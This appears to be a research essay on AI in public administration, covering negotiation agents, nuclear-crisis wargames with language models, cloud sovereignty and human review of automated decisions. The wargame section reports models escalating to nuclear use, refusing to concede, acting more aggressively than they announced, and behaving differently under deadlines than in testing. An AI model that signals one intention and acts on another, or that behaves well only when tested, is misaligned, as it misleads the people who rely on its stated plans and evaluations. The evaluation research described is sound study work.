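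The prisoner's dilemma tests whether an opponent can exploit a player. A ministry that used a highly cooperative model to buy land might reach agreements quickly but pay too much. The game leaves out much of what negotiators do, such as discovering the other side's limits and proposing new terms. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that AI could be good at arguing for the ministry's price, although a landowner with €600,000 at stake may be harder to persuade than a paid participant.

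Another weakness would appear only with repeated use. If many authorities use the same commercial model to negotiate, a landowner can rent it, give it the authority's published documents and rehearse the sale many times. Human negotiators have habits too, but a landowner can't practise against a copy of one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) similarly argues that knowing which model a military rival uses may make the rival's decisions easier to predict. An authority could vary its opening offers at random, but it would also have to vary how it responds to threats and delays.

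### Gaining by being unable to back down

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way to do this is to delegate the negotiation to an agent who has no power to concede.

For the clinic plot, a price midway between the owner's minimum of €1.4 million and the authority's maximum of €2 million would give each side a gain of €300,000. Suppose the authority hands the purchase to software that cannot pay more than €1.45 million, and the authority proves this limit to the owner. The owner can accept a gain of €50,000 or lose the sale. If the owner accepts, the authority gains €550,000 because it can no longer agree to a higher price.

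The owner can use the same tactic by negotiating through an agent that cannot accept less than €1.95 million. The table gives the authority's gain first and the owner's second, in thousands of euros.

| | Owner stays flexible | Owner commits to at least €1.95m |
|---|---|---|
| Authority stays flexible | 300, 300 | 50, 550 |
| Authority commits to at most €1.45m | 550, 50 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best by committing if the other stays flexible. If both commit before learning what the other has done, there is no sale, even though dozens of prices would have suited both.

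Game theory can show how often this might happen. If one side expects the other to commit with probability q, its average gain, in thousands of euros, is 550(1 − q) if it commits and 300(1 − q) + 50q if it stays flexible. These are equal when q is 5/6, so in the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits with probability 5/6 and they fail to agree in 69% of negotiations. Each gains about €92,000 on average, less than a third of what two flexible negotiators would each get.

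In a military crisis, a failure to agree could mean war. Suppose failure also cost each side €2.2 million. The equilibrium probability of committing would fall from 5/6 to 1/10, so both would commit in one case in a hundred. A higher cost makes rational players commit less often, but some risk remains. The calculation assumes that both sides know the costs and that their agents work as intended. If each government automates retaliation, a false alarm could start a war that neither chose and nobody could stop.

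Payne cites work by Michael Horowitz and others, including survey experiments, which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. For the land purchase, a fixed limit could protect public money from an owner who expects officials to keep raising their bid. But if planners set the limit too low, the authority could lose a good site. If the authority can still raise the limit, it has not fully committed, and an owner who knows this may wait for it to do so.

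### AI in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of how language models act in a crisis. Eight agents, all using the same model, each led an invented country for 14 turns. They could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, while a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident at all, and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

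No model showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the 14 turns, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7%. The average escalation scores are less informative because they add up each model's actions, so a model that takes fewer actions can score lower. Llama 2 had the lowest average in the scenario with no incident, although 2.6% of its actions were violent, against 0.03% for Claude 2.0. It seems to have taken fewer than half as many actions as Claude 2.0. Rivera and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept, and these models are now several generations old.

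In a different kind of test, models give advice on situations where nobody responds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built one with the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by experts, which the researchers turned into 66,473 questions by swapping in different countries. In one scenario, a state has rejected a border treaty over land that holds key resources. The model must recommend either accepting the existing border or sending troops to occupy the area.

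CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* covers eight models and reports that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All eight recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China. Two rival governments could therefore describe the same dispute to the same model and receive different advice. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* uses this research to support a call for common tests of crisis behaviour. Such tests could expose biases before governments rely on a model, but they could not establish how much escalation would be right. Jensen and colleagues stress that their own scenarios have no correct answers.

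Payne's 2026 simulations come closer to a real contest. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally an "accident" made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent did not know it was accidental.

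| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude three games in which a model played a copy of itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident worsened a severe action by GPT-5.2.

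Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its reliability when little was at stake was therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before time ran out. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was. But the samples are small, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

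The rules of the game also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead ended the game. Players could see the results of earlier turns. A refusal to concede may therefore show that a model was playing to win, rather than that it would refuse in a real crisis. The rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 often held back under the same rules and lost.

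League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result. In their game, models playing two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective may drive escalation more than the model does. If so, the official who writes the instructions could matter more than the choice of supplier. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design explains the result.

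Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the training texts are the cause. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to win could draw out patterns that a model learned from such texts. League and Dawson propose separating them by running a few hundred games with a single model, changing the goals and the form of the moves independently.

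More games would not remove every limit. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about the people who control nuclear weapons. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may increasingly make such decisions together, so both need study. One way to study both is to have people play against a model. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame by NSI, an institute at George Mason University, fifteen NATO military representatives faced a ChatGPT system playing Russia in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. NSI prompted the system to consider Russian priorities, institutions and the risk of escalation, so the participants were partly playing against NSI's view of Russia.

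Nobody can check any of these games against a real nuclear war between two states. Repeating a game a thousand times would measure a model's tendencies in that game precisely, but it would not show whether they carry over to a real crisis. Simulations can still reveal dangerous behaviour, such as GPT-5.2's change under a deadline, but they provide much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### Agents for people who cannot negotiate for themselves

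The case for AI negotiators is strongest in ordinary disputes, where one side has experts and the other has none. Suppose an agency has overpaid a carer's benefit and demands €1,200 back. An AI agent acting for the carer could check the calculation, find the rule on hardship and propose 24 payments of €50 instead of 12 of €100. The agency might also prefer this if the carer would fall behind on the higher payments. The carer could have proposed the same plan, but may not have known it was possible.

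Agents could also find agreements that experienced negotiators miss by arguing only about price. Suppose the owner of the clinic plot wants to keep using a shed there until spring. Doing so is worth €40,000 to the owner and would cost the authority €10,000. The authority would like ambulances to cross the owner's neighbouring field, which is worth €90,000 to it and would cost the owner €20,000. Including both terms would create another €100,000 of benefit for the two sides to share. Two agents could work through hundreds of such terms in the time people take to discuss three.

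To find these trades, the agents have to disclose what their side values, which the other side can exploit. An owner who learns that access is worth €90,000 to the authority may ask for €89,000. Both sides could instead give their priorities in confidence to a neutral AI mediator, which would reveal only the proposed deal. They would have to trust whoever runs the mediator, and each would still have a reason to exaggerate.

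A citizen also needs a loyal agent. An agency that supplies the carer's assistant for free may prefer settings that collect its money quickly. A commercial supplier may want to keep the agency as a customer. Lawyers have a duty to their clients that limits such conflicts, and legislators could impose a similar duty on the suppliers of AI agents. The agent should also need the carer's approval before accepting any agreement that gives up a right of appeal, because it may lack information about how much that right matters to them.

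Even loyal agents will differ in skill. Claude beat Gemini in five of their six games in Payne's tournament, although both played under the same rules. A nuclear game is only a loose guide to benefit disputes, but the choice of model would probably make some difference there too. Free public agents would help people who cannot afford a good one, but they might not match the best. The agency could reduce the problem by offering everyone in similar circumstances the best repayment terms that any agent has obtained. Two carers with the same income and debt would then repay on the same terms, whichever agents they used.

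## Decisions made far from the people they affect

A carer's AI agent and an agency's software could settle a debt while the carer is at home, the responsible official is in the capital and the computers are abroad. Such a decision still has a location, or rather four of them:

- where the responsible person sits
- where the facts arise
- where the computation runs
- which country's law applies

The official making a decision, the calculations behind it and the law that applied to it used to be in the same place. A tax clerk who assessed the local baker in 1960 worked at a desk a few streets from the bakery, did the sums there and applied the law of the country they both lived in.

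A location-independent decision is one that officials can make away from the people it affects or the facts it rests on. A decision can be remote in one respect and local in another, so the term is exact only if the writer specifies which locations are separate.

### Testing the definition on a tax office

| Arrangement | Responsible person | Facts | Computation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District office in 1960 | District | District | District | National |
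| Remote tax office | Capital | District | Capital | National |
| District office using a cloud model hosted abroad | District | District | Another country | National, plus foreign law over the computers and the supplier |
| District office running an open-weight model | District | District | District | National |

Remote offices have separated officials from local facts, which matters more in some cases than in others. An official in the capital can assess a nurse's tax if her employer reports her wages, because visiting her town would add nothing to the file. A restaurant that takes cash is harder to assess from the capital, because an inspector who eats there on a Friday might see thirty customers when the owner has declared twelve.

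With the cloud model, the official stays in the district, and a taxpayer can still walk in and argue. Only the computation moves abroad, where it is also subject to another country's law. The taxpayer still owes tax under national law, but a foreign government may be able to shut down the computer that calculates it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the district office runs one in its basement, all four locations are the same again, though the office relies on AI as much as it did with the cloud. AI therefore makes remote decisions easier but not necessary. The table leaves out the people who trained the model, who may live on another continent and whose choices still affect the answers the official gets.

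### What distance can improve and what it can cost

One claimed benefit of centralising decisions is better use of scarce expertise. Suppose each of forty districts has ten tax cases a year that involve foreign trusts, and a specialist can handle 200 a year. A central office would need two specialists, while the districts would need one each, idle 95% of the time. In practice, the districts would give the cases to someone who had never seen one before. A good AI model could also bring some of that expertise to the district offices, so that the decisions would not have to move.

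Another reason to centralise decisions is equal treatment. If some offices refuse 10% of similar claims and others refuse 30%, the result depends partly on where the claimant lives. A single office or model can apply one standard, but any mistake in that standard will be repeated everywhere. A uniform procedure may also have unequal effects, as when an agency insists on interviewing a deaf claimant by telephone.

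Remote services can also stay open at all hours, which helps people who work shifts or live far from an office, but an application submitted at midnight may still wait weeks for an official to resolve a discrepancy. Remote services were common well before today's AI. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that by 2016 every US state offered online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food assistance, up from ten states in 2002.

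When decisions on claims move to the capital, the main loss is local context. A local official might know that a mill closed last month and that half the payslips submitted with claims are out of date, but only some of this knowledge can reach the capital as data. Claimants also lose the chance to appeal in person to an official, who could look through their papers and point out a missing page.

Local accountability may weaken too. Suppose a central office wrongly refuses 4,000 claims a year, spread evenly over forty districts. Each district's councillors hear of at most a hundred cases and may take them for isolated errors. If one district office had made all 4,000 mistakes, residents would know whom to blame. Central records could reveal the pattern faster than word of mouth, provided somebody outside the office can see them.

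### Indiana's call centres

Indiana tried to obtain these gains between 2007 and 2009 by replacing local welfare caseworkers with websites, call centres and central document processing. This was remote automation, not modern AI, but it is still useful evidence because the state introduced the system in only some counties, which allowed Wu and Meyer to estimate its effects.

The system covered three programmes for people on low incomes: food assistance (SNAP), health cover (Medicaid) and cash for families with children (TANF). Governor Mitch Daniels complained of errors, fraud and poor service, and officials worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited fraud. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state kept formal authority over the final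 decision on who was eligible.

Previously, each caseworker had looked after particular families and guided them through their applications. Under the new system, workers took tasks from a computerised queue, and claimants spoke to a different person each time they called. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and sent notices that did not explain the mistake. Claimants also had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Some call-centre workers recommended refusing claims early to make their own work look punctual. One woman lost her benefits for missing an interview while she was in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

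IBM's system started in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, reached 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties and 48% of its caseload on the system. It ended the contract that December and returned eligibility work to local offices, giving people more chances to meet a caseworker.

Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the 59 counties with enrolment in the others, before and after each wave. They left out the two most populous counties, which IBM's system had never reached and which were unlike any of the others. The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Food assistance enrolment had followed the same trend in both groups for 18 years beforehand, through several recessions. A simple before-and-after count would have understated the effect, because the financial crisis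 was pushing up applications everywhere.

| Programme | Usual renewal interval | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for families (TANF) | 6 months | −24% | None |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Health cover (Medicaid) | 12 months | −4% | −2% |

The programmes with the most frequent renewals lost the most people. To check whether this was because families on cash assistance are poorer and find paperwork harder, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had received all three benefits before the change. Over three years, this group's enrolment fell by 11.5% for cash, 4.2% for food and almost nothing for health cover. The same people kept one benefit and lost another, which suggests that the procedures caused most of the difference between programmes.

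Some of those who dropped out may have been ineligible, and removing ineligible people was one of the state's aims. At the application stage, the system mainly deterred people who were better off. At renewal, by contrast, people who left food assistance in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than the comparison implied and a disability rate 5.1% higher. It seems unlikely that most of their claims were fraudulent.

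The statistical evidence is weaker for Medicaid than for the other two programmes. Because IBM's system reached whole regions at a time, neighbouring counties may not be independent cases. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the short-run effects on food and cash assistance remained significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on Medicaid was no longer significant.

The study also can't separate the effect of distance from the effects of other changes, such as the private contractor, poor training and intolerance of errors. Enrolment in food assistance began to recover around the time Indiana and IBM agreed on a plan to correct the problems, before the state returned the work to local offices, so bad management probably caused part of the damage. A modern language model could have answered every call and told claimants which page was missing, but it could have helped the woman in hospital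 only if somebody had allowed it to postpone her interview.

### Where the computers are

Indiana moved decisions within one state, under one legal system, but an agency that uses a cloud model may send its computation abroad. Relatively few countries have the machines to run large AI models, most of which use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted the places where six leading cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, rented out GPUs in October 2023.

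They found 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with GPUs, in 30 countries and territories. China had 27 and the United States had 22, between them nearly as many as the other 28 countries and territories combined. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training common AI models. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Most countries had no cloud region from these companies.

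The shortage of H100s matters less to a tax office than it might seem, because training a leading model takes far more computing than using it, and many countries without the newest chips had older ones that can run a finished model. The census also counted regions rather than chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. Companies have built a great deal since 2023. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that his company had recently invested about £23 billion more in the UK (transcript in *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026).

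A country with its own data centres may still have its computation done abroad. Milward said that Microsoft's cloud offered around 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from a model based in the UK. British customers could use the rest from data centres elsewhere.

Having computers within a country's borders does not guarantee that the country controls them, either. As Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue, a state can enforce its rules most easily on computers in its own territory. But *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging a country's control by where its data is located can overstate that control, which also depends on who owns the machines and supplies the parts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European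 tech sovereignty*. Companies that must obey US law therefore run much of the computing on European soil.

Foreign governments and suppliers can restrict a government's use of AI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists export controls, sanctions and platform concentration among the ways decisions elsewhere can limit a country's access to computing. The US government, for example, barred exports of the H100 chip to China. Suppliers can also limit how their products are used. Microsoft prohibits customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and in 2025 it investigated whether Israel's defence ministry had done so. Many people would welcome that rule, but it shows that a company can influence how a foreign ministry uses its software. More routinely, a supplier may retire a version of a model that an agency has spent months testing.

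### The prosecutor's email account

The most disputed case of a foreign supplier cutting off a public body involved email, not AI. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (published by PBS) that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

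Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. These statements are compatible with the report, since a company can disconnect one person and still serve the institution. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

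Milward went further when MPs questioned him in 2026, saying that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. When an MP insisted that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, he answered "We did", and added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off. *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the court and asked for a correction. Microsoft still maintained that the ICC decided on user access.

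Nobody disputes that a prosecutor in the Netherlands lost the account because of an order from Washington, but it is unclear who disabled it. If the court disabled it to protect the rest of its services, the court had formal authority over its users, but the US government had the real authority.

To become less dependent, the court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which a German state-owned company develops (heise online, *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). AI is harder to replace. In August 2026 the court invited suppliers to express interest in providing leading AI models through a gateway, software that passes requests to a choice of models (ICC, *AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway / Router Platform*, 2026). A gateway makes it easier to change supplier, but that won't help if every model on offer comes from companies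 that must obey the same sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court as a whole. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news report from November, describes the sanctions as blocking Microsoft's services, but Cybernews reports that temporary licences allow many ordinary transactions until April 2027, and that one of them covers email, web hosting and video calls. Access to an AI model may not count as a communications service under that licence.

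The EU's Blocking Statute offers some protection by prohibiting European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. But IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) doubts that the threat of a European fine would persuade banks that fear American fines in the billions. The statute also cannot make an American company in the United States keep a server running.

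### Sovereign clouds and open-weight models

Many governments hope to escape this position through sovereign AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems under national law and in the public interest, with enough independent control over data, computing, model adaptation and safety. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

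Sovereign AI concerns where the computation runs and whose law applies, not how close the responsible official is to the people affected. A government could own its data centres, train its own model and still decide every welfare claim from the capital. Indiana's problems came from the distance between officials and claimants.

Foreign companies now sell "sovereign" cloud and AI services too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Microsoft's Cloud for Sovereignty, Nvidia's sovereign AI programme and OpenAI for Countries. A sovereign cloud typically keeps data and computers inside the customer's country and may limit who can operate them. This protects against some risks, such as a broken cable or a foreign technician reading files, but it offers less protection if the parent company's home government orders it to hand over data or cut off service.

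Microsoft described further safeguards to the Business and Trade Committee. Customers can add their own encryption, the company's contracts commit it to defending government customers in US courts, and a product called Azure Local can run some workloads for a period while disconnected. Encryption protects stored data but does not keep a service running, and a model normally has to process text in readable form. The legal commitment is more useful, though a court case may take longer than an agency can go without its software. Azure Local seems the most useful in an emergency, as long as the agency has already moved its essential work there.

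Milward also argued that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. That is a good reason to expect Microsoft to resist. But the MP Charlie Maynard pointed out that the US government has more power over Microsoft than anyone else does, so the company may not be free to decide for itself.

If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot remotely withdraw or change it, and officials can keep using the exact version they tested. The agency still needs electricity, engineers and replacement chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market for those chips, and most come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. An export ban would therefore hurt the agency gradually, as its equipment aged, rather than stop its work immediately.

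Officials also cannot tell why a model gives a particular answer just by looking at its open weights, and correcting what its developers taught it takes considerable skill. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the agency may have to choose between an ageing model and a return to the cloud. An older model may be good enough for reading scanned forms for years, but an agency that has to detect new kinds of fraud would need a newer one sooner.

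Full independence is often unnecessary. Suppose a ministry saves €4 million a year by using a foreign cloud instead of building its own, and an interruption would cost it €100 million. The cloud is cheaper on average if the yearly chance of an interruption is below 4%. If the ministry also spends €500,000 a year to keep an open-weight model ready on local machines, an interruption would cost it €20 million instead. The saving falls to €3.5 million a year, but the cloud is now cheaper on average if the yearly chance of an interruption is below 17.5%.

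This treats an interruption as an accident, but a foreign government can also choose when to threaten one. A ministry that stands to lose €100 million might make a concession worth tens of millions to avoid it. With the backup in place, it would make sense to concede only something worth less than €20 million. The ministry would have to test the backup regularly, because a foreign government that knew the backup didn't work could still demand the larger concession.

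## Whether human approval keeps a decision in human hands

A ministry with its own computers and a tested backup is safer from foreign pressure, but its officials may still accept whatever the software recommends. The common reply to this and most other worries about delegating decisions to AI is that software may draft, rank and recommend, but the decision remains human because nothing takes effect until an official agrees. People in the field call this keeping a "human in the loop".

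An official who must approve a decision has formal authority over it, but has real authority only if they could realistically have decided otherwise. Suppose software recommends stopping a woman's disability payment, and an official has to approve. The official needs time to read her file and enough information to judge it, which means her doctor's letter as well as the software's summary. They also need the competence to notice if the software has applied last year's rule, and the power to refuse, so that the payment continues if they say no.

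Finally, the official must be able to refuse without extra work or penalty. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a page of reasons and counts against a monthly target, a busy official will tend to approve. The records would look the same whether or not these conditions held, because either way they would show that a named person had approved the decision.

### The arithmetic of review

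An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough for a simple check, such as the one in the Scottish consultation trial, but not for reading a medical report.

Suppose the software produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them are wrong, and the officials reviewing them catch one error in five. They correct 100 of the 500 errors and approve the other 400. The catch rate is invented, but an agency could measure its own by adding cases with known errors to the review queue.

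Reviewers also overturn outputs that were right. If they do this to 1% of the 9,500 correct ones, they add 95 errors, and the total falls only from 500 to 495. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c · e > f · (1 − e)

With e at 5% and c at 20%, f must be below about 1.05%. If a better model cut e to 1%, f would have to be below about 0.2%. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a hurried reviewer to improve on it. The formula counts all errors equally, but a reviewer who catches only a few may still be worth paying if those errors would have left somebody without an income.

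Reviewers would presumably catch more errors if they had ten minutes per case. But an official would finish 48 cases a day instead of 400, and the 10,000 cases would take 208 working days instead of 25. An agency that bought the software to save staff time may not want to pay for the extra review time.

### How people treat advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Researchers have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have clear evidence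 that it is more accurate than human judgement.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2022. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. The experiments only compared the two sources of advice, so participants could still have trusted both too much.

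In the second study, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In the experiment reported in *'Just like I thought'*, officers trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers could correct the system when their intuition is sound, but they would also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice.

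*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is more encouraging because it studied real decisions. Staff on an American child-protection hotline used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. The paper's review of earlier research suggests that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on such tools, while having to answer for their decisions makes them more careful.

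The best recent evidence on language models comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a study of 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for US food assistance (SNAP). The researchers gave them 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

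| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers gained from the chatbots' suggestions, but those with the best chatbots scored about 20 points lower than if they had copied every suggestion. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still answered just 65% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22% in the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". But on the easiest questions, where caseworkers did best unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

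The same people therefore trusted the chatbot too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. A reviewer who simply trusted AI more would reject fewer good suggestions but accept more bad ones. Reviewers need a way to tell the two apart, such as a link to the rule the chatbot applied.

These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions. Only 63% of participants passed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. That seems reasonable, since officials who approve 400 cases a day will not read every one with full attention.

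Agencies often cite how frequently officials accept recommendations, but this rate is hard to interpret. In the Swiss refugee trial, placement officers accepted nearly all recommendations, even though many of the recommended cantons were drawn at random. The officers may sensibly have been checking only for special circumstances, but their approval was little evidence that a canton suited a refugee.

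### What failed review cost in Australia and the Netherlands

Two scandals have become the standard warnings about automated government. Their technology was quite different, and neither involved a language model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used data matching and a fixed formula, with no machine learning. It compared a person's yearly income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the scheme spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

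A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Spreading the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, but Robodebt shifted most of this work to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

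Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, report that the Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. A royal commission later called it "neither fair nor legal". Policy Options magazine links the scheme to at least three suicides and reports that the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million in compensation.

The error was in the formula, so a more accurate computer would have repeated it. The royal commission found that government lawyers had doubted as early as 2014 whether the law allowed the formula. Some people in government therefore knew enough to stop the scheme, but for years nobody with the power to stop it did.

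The Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefits, used a machine-learning model to score new applications for the likelihood of a mistake. The model learned from past applications, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials examined the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of why the model had scored someone highly. The officials may also have seen a high score as evidence of fraud in itself.

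This self-learning system influenced which families came under suspicion, but people decided how harshly to treat them. Human investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. Officials read the law strictly and demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors, such as a parent's failure to pay a minor part of the childcare bill. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh therefore give the system too large a role when they blame it for wrongly accusing roughly 35,000 families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

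A legal requirement for human approval might have slowed Robodebt, because Australia had largely removed the human reviewer. It would have changed little in the Dutch case, where a reviewer remained, unless officials had also known the reasons for a score and been free to apply the law less severely.

### Why people feel they lose control

Most citizens never meet the official who reviews their case, so how much control they feel they have may differ from how much anyone actually has. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, used a UK survey experiment to test what affects this sense of control. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short scenarios about taxes, welfare benefits and bail.

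Some scenarios described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it with clear benefits, and a third group added one of three risks to those benefits. The government might become unable to manage without AI because its staff had lost the skill (dependency), people might be unable to challenge a decision effectively (contestability), or nobody might be able to see how the AI had reached its result (assessability).

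After each scenario, respondents rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" on a scale from 1 to 7. Their sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when human officials did the work. It was 0.36 points higher when they read only about AI's benefits, although their trust in government also rose, from 3.21 to 3.71. When the scenario included a risk, the sense of lost control reached 5.36 for the contestability risk and 5.43 for each of the other two, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of the respondents who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

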